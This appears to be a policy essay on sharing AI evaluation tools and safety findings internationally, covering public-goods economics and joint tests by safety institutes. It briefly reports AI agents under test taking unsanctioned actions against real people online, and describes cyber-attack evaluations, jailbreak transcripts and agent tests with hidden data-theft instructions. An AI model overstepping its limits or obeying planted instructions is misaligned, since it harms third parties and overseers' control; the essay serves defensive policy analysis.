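# Sharing AI Evaluation Tools and Safety Findings Internationally While Withholding Details That Aid Attackers

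## What is being shared, and what is being held back?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. AI companies evaluate their own models, and since 2023 several governments have also tested advanced AI systems through public bodies called AI safety institutes. A typical evaluation tests whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The results matter in other countries too, because people there can use the same model or be targeted by someone who does. Most countries, however, have no leading AI company and little experience of testing.

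Many researchers and some governments want to close that gap with a two-part policy. Companies and governments would share whatever helps others test and secure AI systems, and restrict whatever helps someone attack a computer network, a population or a model's own safeguards.

The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to be as open as they can by default, but to hold back details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the evaluation. The last risk has little to do with attackers, because it arises when test questions get out. Developers may then train later models on them, and the test is no longer a useful measure.

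Applying the policy takes some care because the parts of an evaluation differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

### One hacking test in seven layers

Suppose an institute runs a network test to find out whether a new model can break into a company's network. Its engineers build an imitation network of twenty computers, put a secret file on the best-protected one, give the model ordinary hacking tools and tell it to fetch the file. The model succeeds in four of ten attempts.

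Real tests look much like it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, built an imitation corporate network named The Last Ones, on which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI found that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten.

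The table divides the imagined network test into layers. A defender here is anyone trying to test or protect a system, such as another institute or a company's security staff.

| Layer | What it contains | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The program that starts the model, passes on its commands and logs what happens | No need to build one from scratch | Very little |
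| Written protocol | The question, the rule for success, the number of attempts, the budget | A way to judge the result and repeat the procedure | Very little |
| Task design | The kind of network and the chain of steps that leads to the file | A plan for building a comparable test | The outline of an attack, which skilled intruders mostly know |
| Test items | The exact machines, their flaws and the solutions | Exact replication | Material to practise on, or to train a model on |
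| Elicitation settings | The prompts, tools and extra training that drew out the model's best performance | Tests that do not underrate the model | A recipe for the same performance |
| Transcripts | The full record of what the model wrote and did | A check for errors, and a view of how the attack unfolds | Worked examples of attacks that succeeded |
| Summary result | Four successes in ten | A warning, and a sense of how urgent it is | News of which model is worth trying |

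Evaluation software is the easiest part to share. Safety institutes from several countries have already run a joint trial with two such programs, AISI's Inspect and Moonshot, which comes from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that such programs are unlikely to expose sensitive information. They worry that shared infrastructure in general could speed up ordinary AI development, though perhaps only slightly, since so much of it already exists. They also worry that a hostile partner could slip a backdoor into jointly written code, but that risk comes from accepting other people's code, not from publishing one's own.

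The testing protocol can substantially affect a model's score. One part of it is the token budget, which limits how many tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word) the model may use. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with this budget, so each tenfold increase produced roughly the same further gain. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Another institute cannot compare its scores with AISI's unless it knows the budget. Attackers can also apply the finding by using more tokens, so even the protocol gives them a little help.

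People disagree about whether to publish test items. For chemical, biological or hacking evaluations, the Government of Canada would keep the questions and answers from the public and instead publish how the testers built and validated them, perhaps with a few invented samples. It adds that developers can generate new training material from any questions that leak, so withholding only a small share of a test set does little to protect it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), by contrast, introduced an open collection of imitation networks, with tools to run and score attacks on them, arguing that a lack of open, reproducible networks had held back systematic testing. It also found that current AI systems could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish. The systems missed hidden ways in and set off honeypots, decoys that defenders plant to catch intruders. That finding makes openness easier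 to defend today, but it will not hold indefinitely, given how fast AISI's scores have risen.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do on a task. It is the hardest layer to decide whether to share, because defenders and attackers want it for the same reason. A tester who skips it may pass a dangerous model as harmless, yet instructions that let a foreign institute reach a model's full hacking ability would do the same for a criminal who obtained them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, puts detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area" for this reason and would have institutes decide case by case. Much depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a piece of information, or with a model, than without it. Some test settings offer outsiders little uplift because they cannot copy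 them. For example, AISI explains in its *Incident Report* (2026) that as a trusted tester it can switch off the filters that developers use to block misuse, but knowing this does not let a criminal switch them off.

Transcripts raise a similar problem. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members of the institutes' international network recommend analysing them as a check on quality. But the transcript of a successful jailbreak contains the prompt that got past the model's safeguards. The Government of Canada compares full publication of such tests to handing the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". It would send the details securely to the model's developer and to trusted government bodies, and give everyone else a general description.

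The last item, the summary result, also carries some risk, although it looks harmless. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the specific details create the risk, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Test items, elicitation settings and transcripts are data hazards. In an idea hazard, the general notion is enough for a capable person to work out the rest, so task design can be an idea hazard even with every machine name removed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially effective method among many that are already public. The summary result "four in ten" creates this hazard because it shortens an attacker's search through countless options.

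AISI's comparison of open and closed models is also useful to both defenders and attackers. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, came out in June 2026 and did as well on 70 hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Security staff can infer that they have about four months after a hacking ability appears in a closed model before it appears in one that no company can withdraw, while criminals can learn which free model to download.

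The case for publishing summaries anyway is fairly strong. Defenders don't prepare for dangers they never hear about, and AISI published its results with plain advice about security updates and access controls. It also noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that a model could breach a well-defended company. Clumsy suppression also often backfires, according to Bostrom, because an adversary who notices the concealment concludes that the secret is worth having.

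Besides test results, evaluators can share what they know about containment, the measures that limit what a model, or someone who steals or misuses it, can reach or affect. In the network test, containment means keeping the model's attacks inside the imitation network. Evaluators can also share what they learn from AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm. Some definitions also include near misses. In July 2026, AI agents under test at AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute found no resulting harm and disclosed the incident so that others could learn from it.

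### Who holds the information

AI companies hold most of what an attacker or a rival would want, including the models themselves, and they have trade secrets to protect. Thurnherr warns that a company may stop sharing information with its national institute if the institute passes it on too freely, at least where no law requires the company to disclose it. Thurnherr would let the British and American institutes consider sharing test results with foreign partners once a model is on the market, but would have them withhold those results by default before release, when they are more sensitive. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, deals with biological tests and allows public reports to include the research question, the broad scientific field and the general method. In the network test, that would cover roughly the written protocol.

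The safety institutes act as intermediaries between the companies and everyone else. AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends it had seen. AISI belongs to a network with counterparts from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States, but China is not a member.

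Chinese and Western scientists meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. IDAIS can persuade governments but cannot bind them.

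The American and Chinese governments are the ones that most need persuading. Their researchers already work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 more American papers on AI safety have had co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Official relations are worse. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and accuses it of trying to extract capabilities from American AI systems, while China accuses the United States of wanting a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China but have also called for cooperation with China on safety.

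### From Bletchley to Venice and after

In November 2023 the United States and China, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", put evaluation metrics and safety testing tools on their agenda, and promised to support an inclusive research network. Later efforts were narrower. The leaders' statement from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published, lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which began work that November in San Francisco, built on what governments had agreed in Seoul.

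Between those two events, IDAIS met in Venice on 6–8 September 2024 to discuss how to enforce limits on AI development (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). The scientists argued in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that states should recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one party's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues took up the idea in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). The Venice group wanted states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", apart from their competition over capabilities. It proposed requiring developers to show that their most capable models are safe, creating international funds for safety and verification research,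 and making emergency agreements that would include incident reporting. It did not discuss which safety findings should stay secret, but it did ask for privacy-preserving ways to check a developer's evaluation results, which would have little purpose if everything were public.

The institutes' network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, took up that missing question. In a statement that MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) dates to 12 February, its members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but AISI noted that what to share and what to keep back was still among their open questions. Scientific contact with China continued, for instance at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 that led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus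 2026* (2026), whose contributors include researchers from Fudan University and Huawei. In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. In September the US Treasury secretary proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Two days earlier, President Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of American chip controls, but a government that cannot get a withheld test method could make the same complaint.

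## Are evaluation tools and safety findings public goods?

The scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good. Only some parts of an AI evaluation have both properties that define a public good. The label matters for funding as well as openness, because if test suites are public goods, countries will probably build too few of them, even when every country would gain.

### Rivalry and exclusion

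The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the concept of rivalry to the economist Paul Samuelson, who described it in 1954, and excludability to Richard Musgrave, who added it in 1959. A grain of rice is rivalrous because only one person can eat it, and a symphony is not. Land is excludable because its owner can fence it off, but a streetlight is not, because the person who pays for it can't stop the neighbours from seeing by it. Together the two properties define four kinds of good, shown here with examples from AI testing.

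| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner can shut outsiders out** | Private good: a tester's working hours, computer chips | Club good: test results that a few institutes share among themselves |
| **Nobody can shut outsiders out** | Common resource: published test questions | Public good: published test software, a lower risk of global catastrophe |

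Published test questions are a common resource, like a stock of fish. They lose value once developers train on them, much as one fleet's catch leaves less for the next. Published software doesn't lose value this way. The models themselves are closest to club goods. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) points out that a language model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user, yet its owner can refuse access.

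A good can move from one kind to another. Radio was a public good while anyone with a receiver could tune in, and it stopped being one when digital technology let broadcasters exclude people. Whether people can be excluded also depends on law. A fence, for example, protects land mainly by marking a right that courts will enforce. An institute's test software is therefore a public good only while the institute chooses to publish it.

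### Why four countries might not build a test they all want

Suppose a suite of hacking tests costs $12 million to build and is worth $5 million to each of four countries. Once it exists, all four can use it, so its total value is $20 million and building it would leave them $8 million better off between them. But a country that built it alone would lose $7 million, so none of them does.

They could split the bill, but then each would prefer to leave it to the others.

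| Countries paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | – |

A country does better by not paying if the others will build the suite anyway. But if all four countries reason this way, nobody builds the suite, although each would have gained 2 by sharing the cost. This is the free-rider problem. With two players, it has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

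Three of the countries could avoid this outcome by agreeing to build the suite only if all three pay. Each would then know that if it withdrew, the project would fail and it would lose its gain of 1. *The Free Rider Problem*, another article in the Stanford encyclopedia, describes how a subgroup like this can come out ahead while paying for everyone, though its members may resent the country that gets 5 without paying.

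Samuelson's condition gives the efficient amount to build. Countries should keep adding to a public good as long as the sum of everyone's marginal benefit (the value of a little more of it) exceeds the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ > MC

Say a chemistry section would cost another 6 and be worth 2 to each of the four countries. The total benefit is 8, so they should add it. If a further section also cost 6 but was worth only 1 to each country, the total benefit would be 4, so they should leave it out. For a private good, by contrast, one buyer's benefit has to cover the cost.

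Suppose one of the four countries has far more to lose from hacking, so the basic suite is worth 15 to it. It builds the suite alone for a net gain of 3, and the other three gain 5 each without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Britain, whose institute wrote Inspect, is in a somewhat similar position. But a privileged group can still end up with too little of the good. Suppose the chemistry section costs 6 and is worth 5 to the country with the most to lose and 2 to each of the others. Its total value is 11, but that country won't pay for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that powerful states may set standards that mainly suit themselves, and that by acting separately these states may speed up the race between them.

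Charging each country in proportion to its benefit is difficult because the countries know what the suite is worth to them and the organiser doesn't. Each country therefore has a reason to understate the suite's value and leave the others to pay a larger share.

Several authors expect AI safety work to be undersupplied, as public goods tend to be. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that safety may be underfunded by default and proposes a joint international research project to pool contributions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts too little exploratory safety research because upfront costs are high and the benefits spill over to others. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to preparation for failures, where the benefits are spread widely but the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for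 standby capacity.

These arguments infer a shortage from incentives, but Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that far less free riding occurs than traditional theory implies. One explanation they offer is that the amount of a public good provided isn't always the sum of individual contributions.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest participant

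Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained that the supply of a good may depend on the largest or the smallest contribution instead of the sum. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, built a theory of global public goods around the same distinction, separating goods that one state or a few can supply by their best effort, goods that depend on the combined effort of all states, and goods that depend on the states that contribute least.

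Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, gives Barrett's examples. One country could protect everybody by building a missile system to deflect an asteroid. Protecting the ozone layer takes many countries working together, though not every small one. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from anywhere it survives.

If four countries put efforts of 9, 4, 2 and 1 into a public good, its supply is 9 under the best-effort rule, 16 under the total-effort rule and 1 under the weakest-participant rule. If the last country adds one more unit, the supply stays at 9 under the best-effort rule but rises to 17 under the total-effort rule and to 2 under the weakest-participant rule.

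Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models who does the work in each case, with computer security in mind. If efforts add up, or if only the best effort counts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does everything and the rest free ride. If the weakest effort counts, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from exceeding it. The model also implies that adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-participant system less reliable. The experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer agreed with the theory that free riding is greatest for best-effort goods and least for weakest-participant goods. However, effort can still be very low when free riding is rare, since participants can all match one another at a low level.

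A testing tool is mostly a best-effort good. Once one institute has written a good program for running tests, a second adds little. The main questions are who should pay and what the tool should do, and nobody has to police its users. But the tool needs upkeep as models change. A country that paid for the first version may not want to maintain it forever, and the tool may come to depend on many contributors.

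A body of findings fits the total-effort rule better, although Barrett's table lists knowledge under best effort. Barrett's classification suits a single discovery, such as a way to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, because once one laboratory has made it, nobody else needs to. Findings about AI systems are mostly narrower. A test of one model's hacking ability reveals little about another model's knowledge of biology, or about how either model behaves in Swahili, and a new version of a model may make earlier results out of date. Coverage therefore grows as more institutes run tests, provided they don't all test the same thing. But Varian reports Hirshleifer's result that, for goods like this, the shortfall in provision grows with the number of contributors.

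Adopting containment is closest to a weakest-participant good. If five laboratories hold models that could do serious damage and one has poor security, a thief will go to that one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the report of the May meeting in Singapore, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The difficulty was getting developers to use them. The rule isn't exact, because well-defended networks elsewhere would limit what a stolen model could do, and a country with no dangerous models has none to secure. But the number of holders is growing. The same report puts models that anyone can download between 3 and 12 months behind the leading closed ones, and by Varian's reasoning each new holder of a dangerous model makes the whole group less safe.

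The remedy depends on the type of good. For best-effort and total-effort goods, Varian would fine whoever can prevent failure most cheaply, by the amount that a failure costs everyone else. For weakest-participant goods such fines don't generally work, so Varian recommends setting a standard of care and penalizing only those who fall below it. Countries could apply this approach to containment by agreeing on minimum security for laboratories. They would also have a selfish reason to help poorer or less experienced laboratories meet that minimum.

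Total-effort goods need broad participation, and Barrett compares two treaties to show how countries can get it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that stayed out once enough others had joined, which made staying out expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only the 38 wealthiest countries. More than 150 others could benefit without cutting their own emissions, and the wealthy ones doubted that their own cuts would be enough. Anomaly finds the comparison incomplete, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that damage ozone but not for fossil fuels. Safety work has both kinds of cost, since using a published test program is cheap but holding back a profitable model during testing is not.

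### An early application to AI

An essay by AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applied Barrett's categories to "friendly AI", meaning superintelligent AI that is safe and benefits everyone. It treated the technical problem of giving such a system good values and keeping it under control as a best-effort good, like asteroid defence. Some government would probably make a serious attempt at it, unless a race between countries interfered.

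The essay expressed more concern about another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint, in which states supply a good by not doing something. A country that controlled a superintelligence might keep its benefits for itself or its allies. Other countries, expecting this, would race to develop one first, leaving less time for safety. Barrett's model for mutual restraint is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which depends on every nuclear power holding back. The essay expressed hope that a similar taboo might form around AI if governments understood the danger well enough.

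It assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, but companies lead it today. A company can't expect to recover the full value of a safer world, so the asteroid comparison is too optimistic when companies are left to solve a technical problem. But the distinction between solving the problem and showing restraint still holds, because publishing a test that detects a dangerous ability doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that fails it.

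### Which part of AI safety is the public good?

Blomquist and colleagues, who work at universities and policy groups in several countries, including China, Britain and the United States, found that people mean different things when they call AI safety a global public good. In the Venice statement, the term meant technical safeguards and verification. In the Manhattan Declaration, which AI experts issued the same month, it meant scientific understanding. A group of Chinese scholars used it to mean the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included development infrastructure as well. Participants in a workshop on the paper suggested adding human agency, a common stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity.

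Some claims that something is a global public good stretch the concept a long way. Anomaly criticised Barrett for calling human rights a global public good, arguing that the concept is useful because it covers outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. A lower chance that AI helps someone start a pandemic is clearly such an outcome, but "AI systems that serve humanity" is not, because people disagree about what would serve humanity.

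Blomquist and colleagues sort candidate public goods into three levels. The technical level consists of safe systems, open testing tools and safety protocols. The knowledge level is scientific understanding, which benefits from wide participation even though the expertise to use it is concentrated in a few places. The institutional level consists of rules, best practices and incident response procedures, which one country can copy without taking anything from another. At every level, they distinguish safety, the good people ultimately want, from the tools that help supply it. A tool may be excludable, or may need scarce staff and chips, but that doesn't change whether the safety it produces is a public good.

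The paper also raises three difficulties with treating AI safety as a global public good. One is that doing so dilutes responsibility. A few companies and states build the most powerful systems, and they may do less about safety if it is everybody's job. They may already be reluctant. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that those best placed to regulate AI are the least interested in doing so. The political danger is real, but the economics doesn't require equal burdens. Varian's fine falls on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply, which for a flaw in an AI model will usually be its developer.

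Another difficulty is that safety work and capability work overlap. Research into how a model reaches its answers may help people both supervise it and build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues think monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability. They list alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), reliability improvements and some advanced evaluations as harder to separate. Evaluation appears on both lists, so a government can't settle what to share by approving or banning "evaluations" as a whole. The overlap also lets a company describe ordinary product improvements as safety work.

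### The fairness objection

The remaining difficulty is that most developing countries did not create the risks, and some fear that safety requirements will slow their access to a technology they need for growth. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where poorer countries argued that emissions limits would hold back their industries. Governments responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but not the same ones. Critics of climate policy have gone further, arguing that talk of global public goods lets powerful states impose uniform rules for a problem they largely caused.

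Economic theory gives the objection some support. Nobody can opt out of a public good, so everyone gets the level that others provide, even those who would have chosen a different one. A poor country might reasonably accept slightly more AI risk in exchange for faster growth, and a global standard would take that choice away.

A free tool may also be worth little to a country that can't use it. Suppose two of the four countries in the earlier example have nobody trained to run the tests, so the suite is worth 1 to each of them instead of 5. The total value falls from 20 to 12, which only equals the cost, so there is no longer any reason to build the suite. Training staff in those two countries would bring the total back to 20, so it would be worth spending up to 8 on the training, even for someone who cared only about the total and not about fairness.

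Some people argue that the distribution of costs matters less than it seems because safe AI will eventually make every economy richer. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that developing countries can accept this argument while they have little say in how others build AI or set its rules. Exempting these countries from safety duties also causes problems, as the Kyoto Protocol showed. An exemption would be particularly risky for containment, because it would leave a poorly secured laboratory just as vulnerable to theft. Paying for that laboratory's security would address both the unfairness and the risk.

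### If a finding can stay secret, is it a public good at all?

The main objection to this approach is that it seems to turn public goods into club goods on purpose, because it depends on withholding some details. An institute that discovers how to get past a model's safeguards can keep the method to itself or tell only its allies. The finding is then excludable, which makes it a club good.

The objection is correct about the finding itself. *The Free Rider Problem* argues that exclusion generally depends on technology, not logic, and encrypting a file is an easy way to exclude people. But exclusion may not last. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread through the field eventually, because researchers tend to publish their papers and code openly.

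The usual reply is that even a private finding can benefit everyone. Suppose the institute reports the method privately to the model's developer, who repairs the safeguards. Criminals everywhere lose a tool, which makes people safer even in countries that never heard of the problem. The institute and the developer kept the finding to themselves, but nobody can be excluded from the lower risk. Blomquist and colleagues list a related question for future research: whether a safety measure can have benefits that its owner restricts and failures that harm everyone.

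The reply works only if whoever receives the finding can remove the danger for everybody, not just for themselves. An institute might learn that a new model is good at breaking into a common type of banking software, and warn only its own country's banks. Those banks would fix the weakness and attackers would move on to banks elsewhere, so secrecy would have shifted the risk without lowering it. The reply is weaker still for containment. If an institute shares a better way of securing models only within its club, laboratories outside remain easy to steal from, and the club's members suffer from whatever is stolen.

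Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, also explains that once a pure public good exists, excluding anyone is inefficient because serving another user takes no extra resources. This argument applies to test software but not to a transcript of a successful attack, because giving it to another reader may greatly harm other people. Suppose that releasing a transcript to one more party is worth 5 to that party but raises expected losses from attacks by 2 for each of four countries. The total harm is 8, which exceeds the benefit, so Samuelson's sum now favours withholding the transcript.

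Clubs have the clear advantage that they can make people pay. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, which found that individual and group interests are usually easiest to align when a good is excludable but not rivalrous. In the four-country example, if only those who pay can use the test suite, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 5. Paying 3 for a net gain of 2 becomes the better choice, so the suite gets built. But a fifth country that can't afford the fee goes without, although letting it in would have cost nothing. Holders of excludable results can also trade them for other concessions.

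*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes that its joint research project publish insights that matter for safety so that every country could use them. Member states would jointly own the project's commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join and contribute. This arrangement requires distinguishing safety insights from commercially valuable inventions, which is hard for some of the most useful research because safety and capability overlap.

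## What do countries gain by sharing evaluation methods, and how much do they share?

A country gives up little by sharing test software, but its government may still ask what it gains, especially if its own institute already knows how to test. Thurnherr considers this question for Britain and the United States, which have the most to share, and names three benefits: consensus on standards, trust, and capacity.

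When institutes test in different ways, a company that sells one model in ten countries may have to meet ten sets of requirements, and reconciling them takes effort that could have gone into safety. Developers also have a reason to move to whichever country has the weakest requirements. Stricter countries would suffer too, because a badly tested model can do harm across borders. Sharing methods and the evidence behind them gives governments a basis for agreement. Thurnherr doesn't expect them to agree on everything, since how much risk to accept may be a political choice for each country. Estimates of how likely an event is, though, should rest on evidence.

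One argument for sharing is that it builds trust. The British and American institutes learn things from AI companies that other governments can't, which could cause resentment. Openness would show that the two institutes take their position seriously, and might make their partners more willing to cooperate if closer cooperation became necessary. The effect is plausible but hard to measure.

The most practical benefit is added capacity. A new institute that couldn't build a test alone can start with working software and a protocol that others have already used, then assign its few staff to local languages or local kinds of fraud. Thurnherr adds that the institutes that share also benefit. The British and American institutes have limited capacity themselves, and partners who don't have to repeat their work can add to it.

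Sharing also lets institutes test in more languages. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, note that tests of AI agents, which plan and use software tools to complete a task, are almost all in English. They translated one such test into ten languages, mostly by machine, and ran seven agents on it. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, and larger models didn't close the gap. The test measured competence, not safety, but an institute that tests safety only in English can't know whether its results hold in other languages.

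### Inspect and Moonshot

Britain's AISI released Inspect as free, open-source software in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, decides how the model should work on them and sets a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the model through the tasks, each of which may take many steps, scores the outcomes and keeps a detailed log. Because the whole test is written in code, another institute can run it on a different model without having to rebuild the test.

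Inspect's companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, saying some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments use it too, though AISI doesn't name them. This is good evidence that shared software saves work, at least for organisations that already have skilled engineers.

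Besides software, an institute's researchers need a safe place to run untrusted code, a record of their calls to model providers, and enough computing power to host large models. In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which explains how it handles these needs and links to the code where that is open. A new institute can copy most of the methods, but a country without a supercomputer can't use the guide to running the largest open models on one.

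Singapore's Moonshot does a similar job. Like Inspect, it comes with many public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Singapore's institute has used Moonshot to run two large tests for the international network of institutes and has published the question sets from one of them in Moonshot's public code repository.

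### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Whether safeguards hold in different languages | Whether agents commit fraud or leak private data |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One closed and one open model, both unnamed |
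| **Languages** | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| **Material** | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks per language |
| **Led by** | Britain, Singapore, United States | Singapore | Singapore |

The exercises of February and July 2025 also had cybersecurity strands, and Britain led the one in July.

The first test was a trial of the procedure, described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, along with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text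 in different ways and allowed it different lengths of reasoning. Once these differences were corrected, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. They differed because the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, not because of an error. A government that saw only the two scores could easily have concluded that they came from different models. As with token budgets, countries have to exchange their methods along with their scores.

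The second test measured whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated questions about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore put the questions to both models. Another AI model then judged each answer, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

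Human reviewers rated 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Acceptance rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

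The most useful finding was that the AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. An institute with no Japanese speakers would have had to rely on that judge.

Translation also caused problems. Canada's team translated questions into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests written to be malicious no longer counted as malicious under that standard. Institutes that share a protocol may still disagree about which answers are harmful.

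The third test, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined agents' actions rather than conversation. The agents used imitation tools, such as a simulated website, so that nothing they did could have real effects. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third kind tested for carelessness, for example by including a password in a file of tweets the agent was supposed to post.

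The closed model passed an average of about 46% of the tasks and the open one about 23%. These figures are far below those of the second test, but they probably overstate the danger because an incompetent agent could score as badly as an unsafe one. An agent could fail the harmless tasks by refusing to help or by being unable to use its tools, and in English about 30% of these tasks failed in execution. Each language also had only 156 tasks, so a two-point difference is about three tasks, and the main results come from a single run.

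AI judges did worse here than in the second test. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The tests were more useful for learning how to test models than for learning which models are safe. Vij and colleagues keep the results anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether Mistral Large or Gemma 2 did better. The institutes shared a great deal about their methods but little that was sensitive, partly because they drew most of their material from question sets that were already public.

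### Who designs the tests and who runs them

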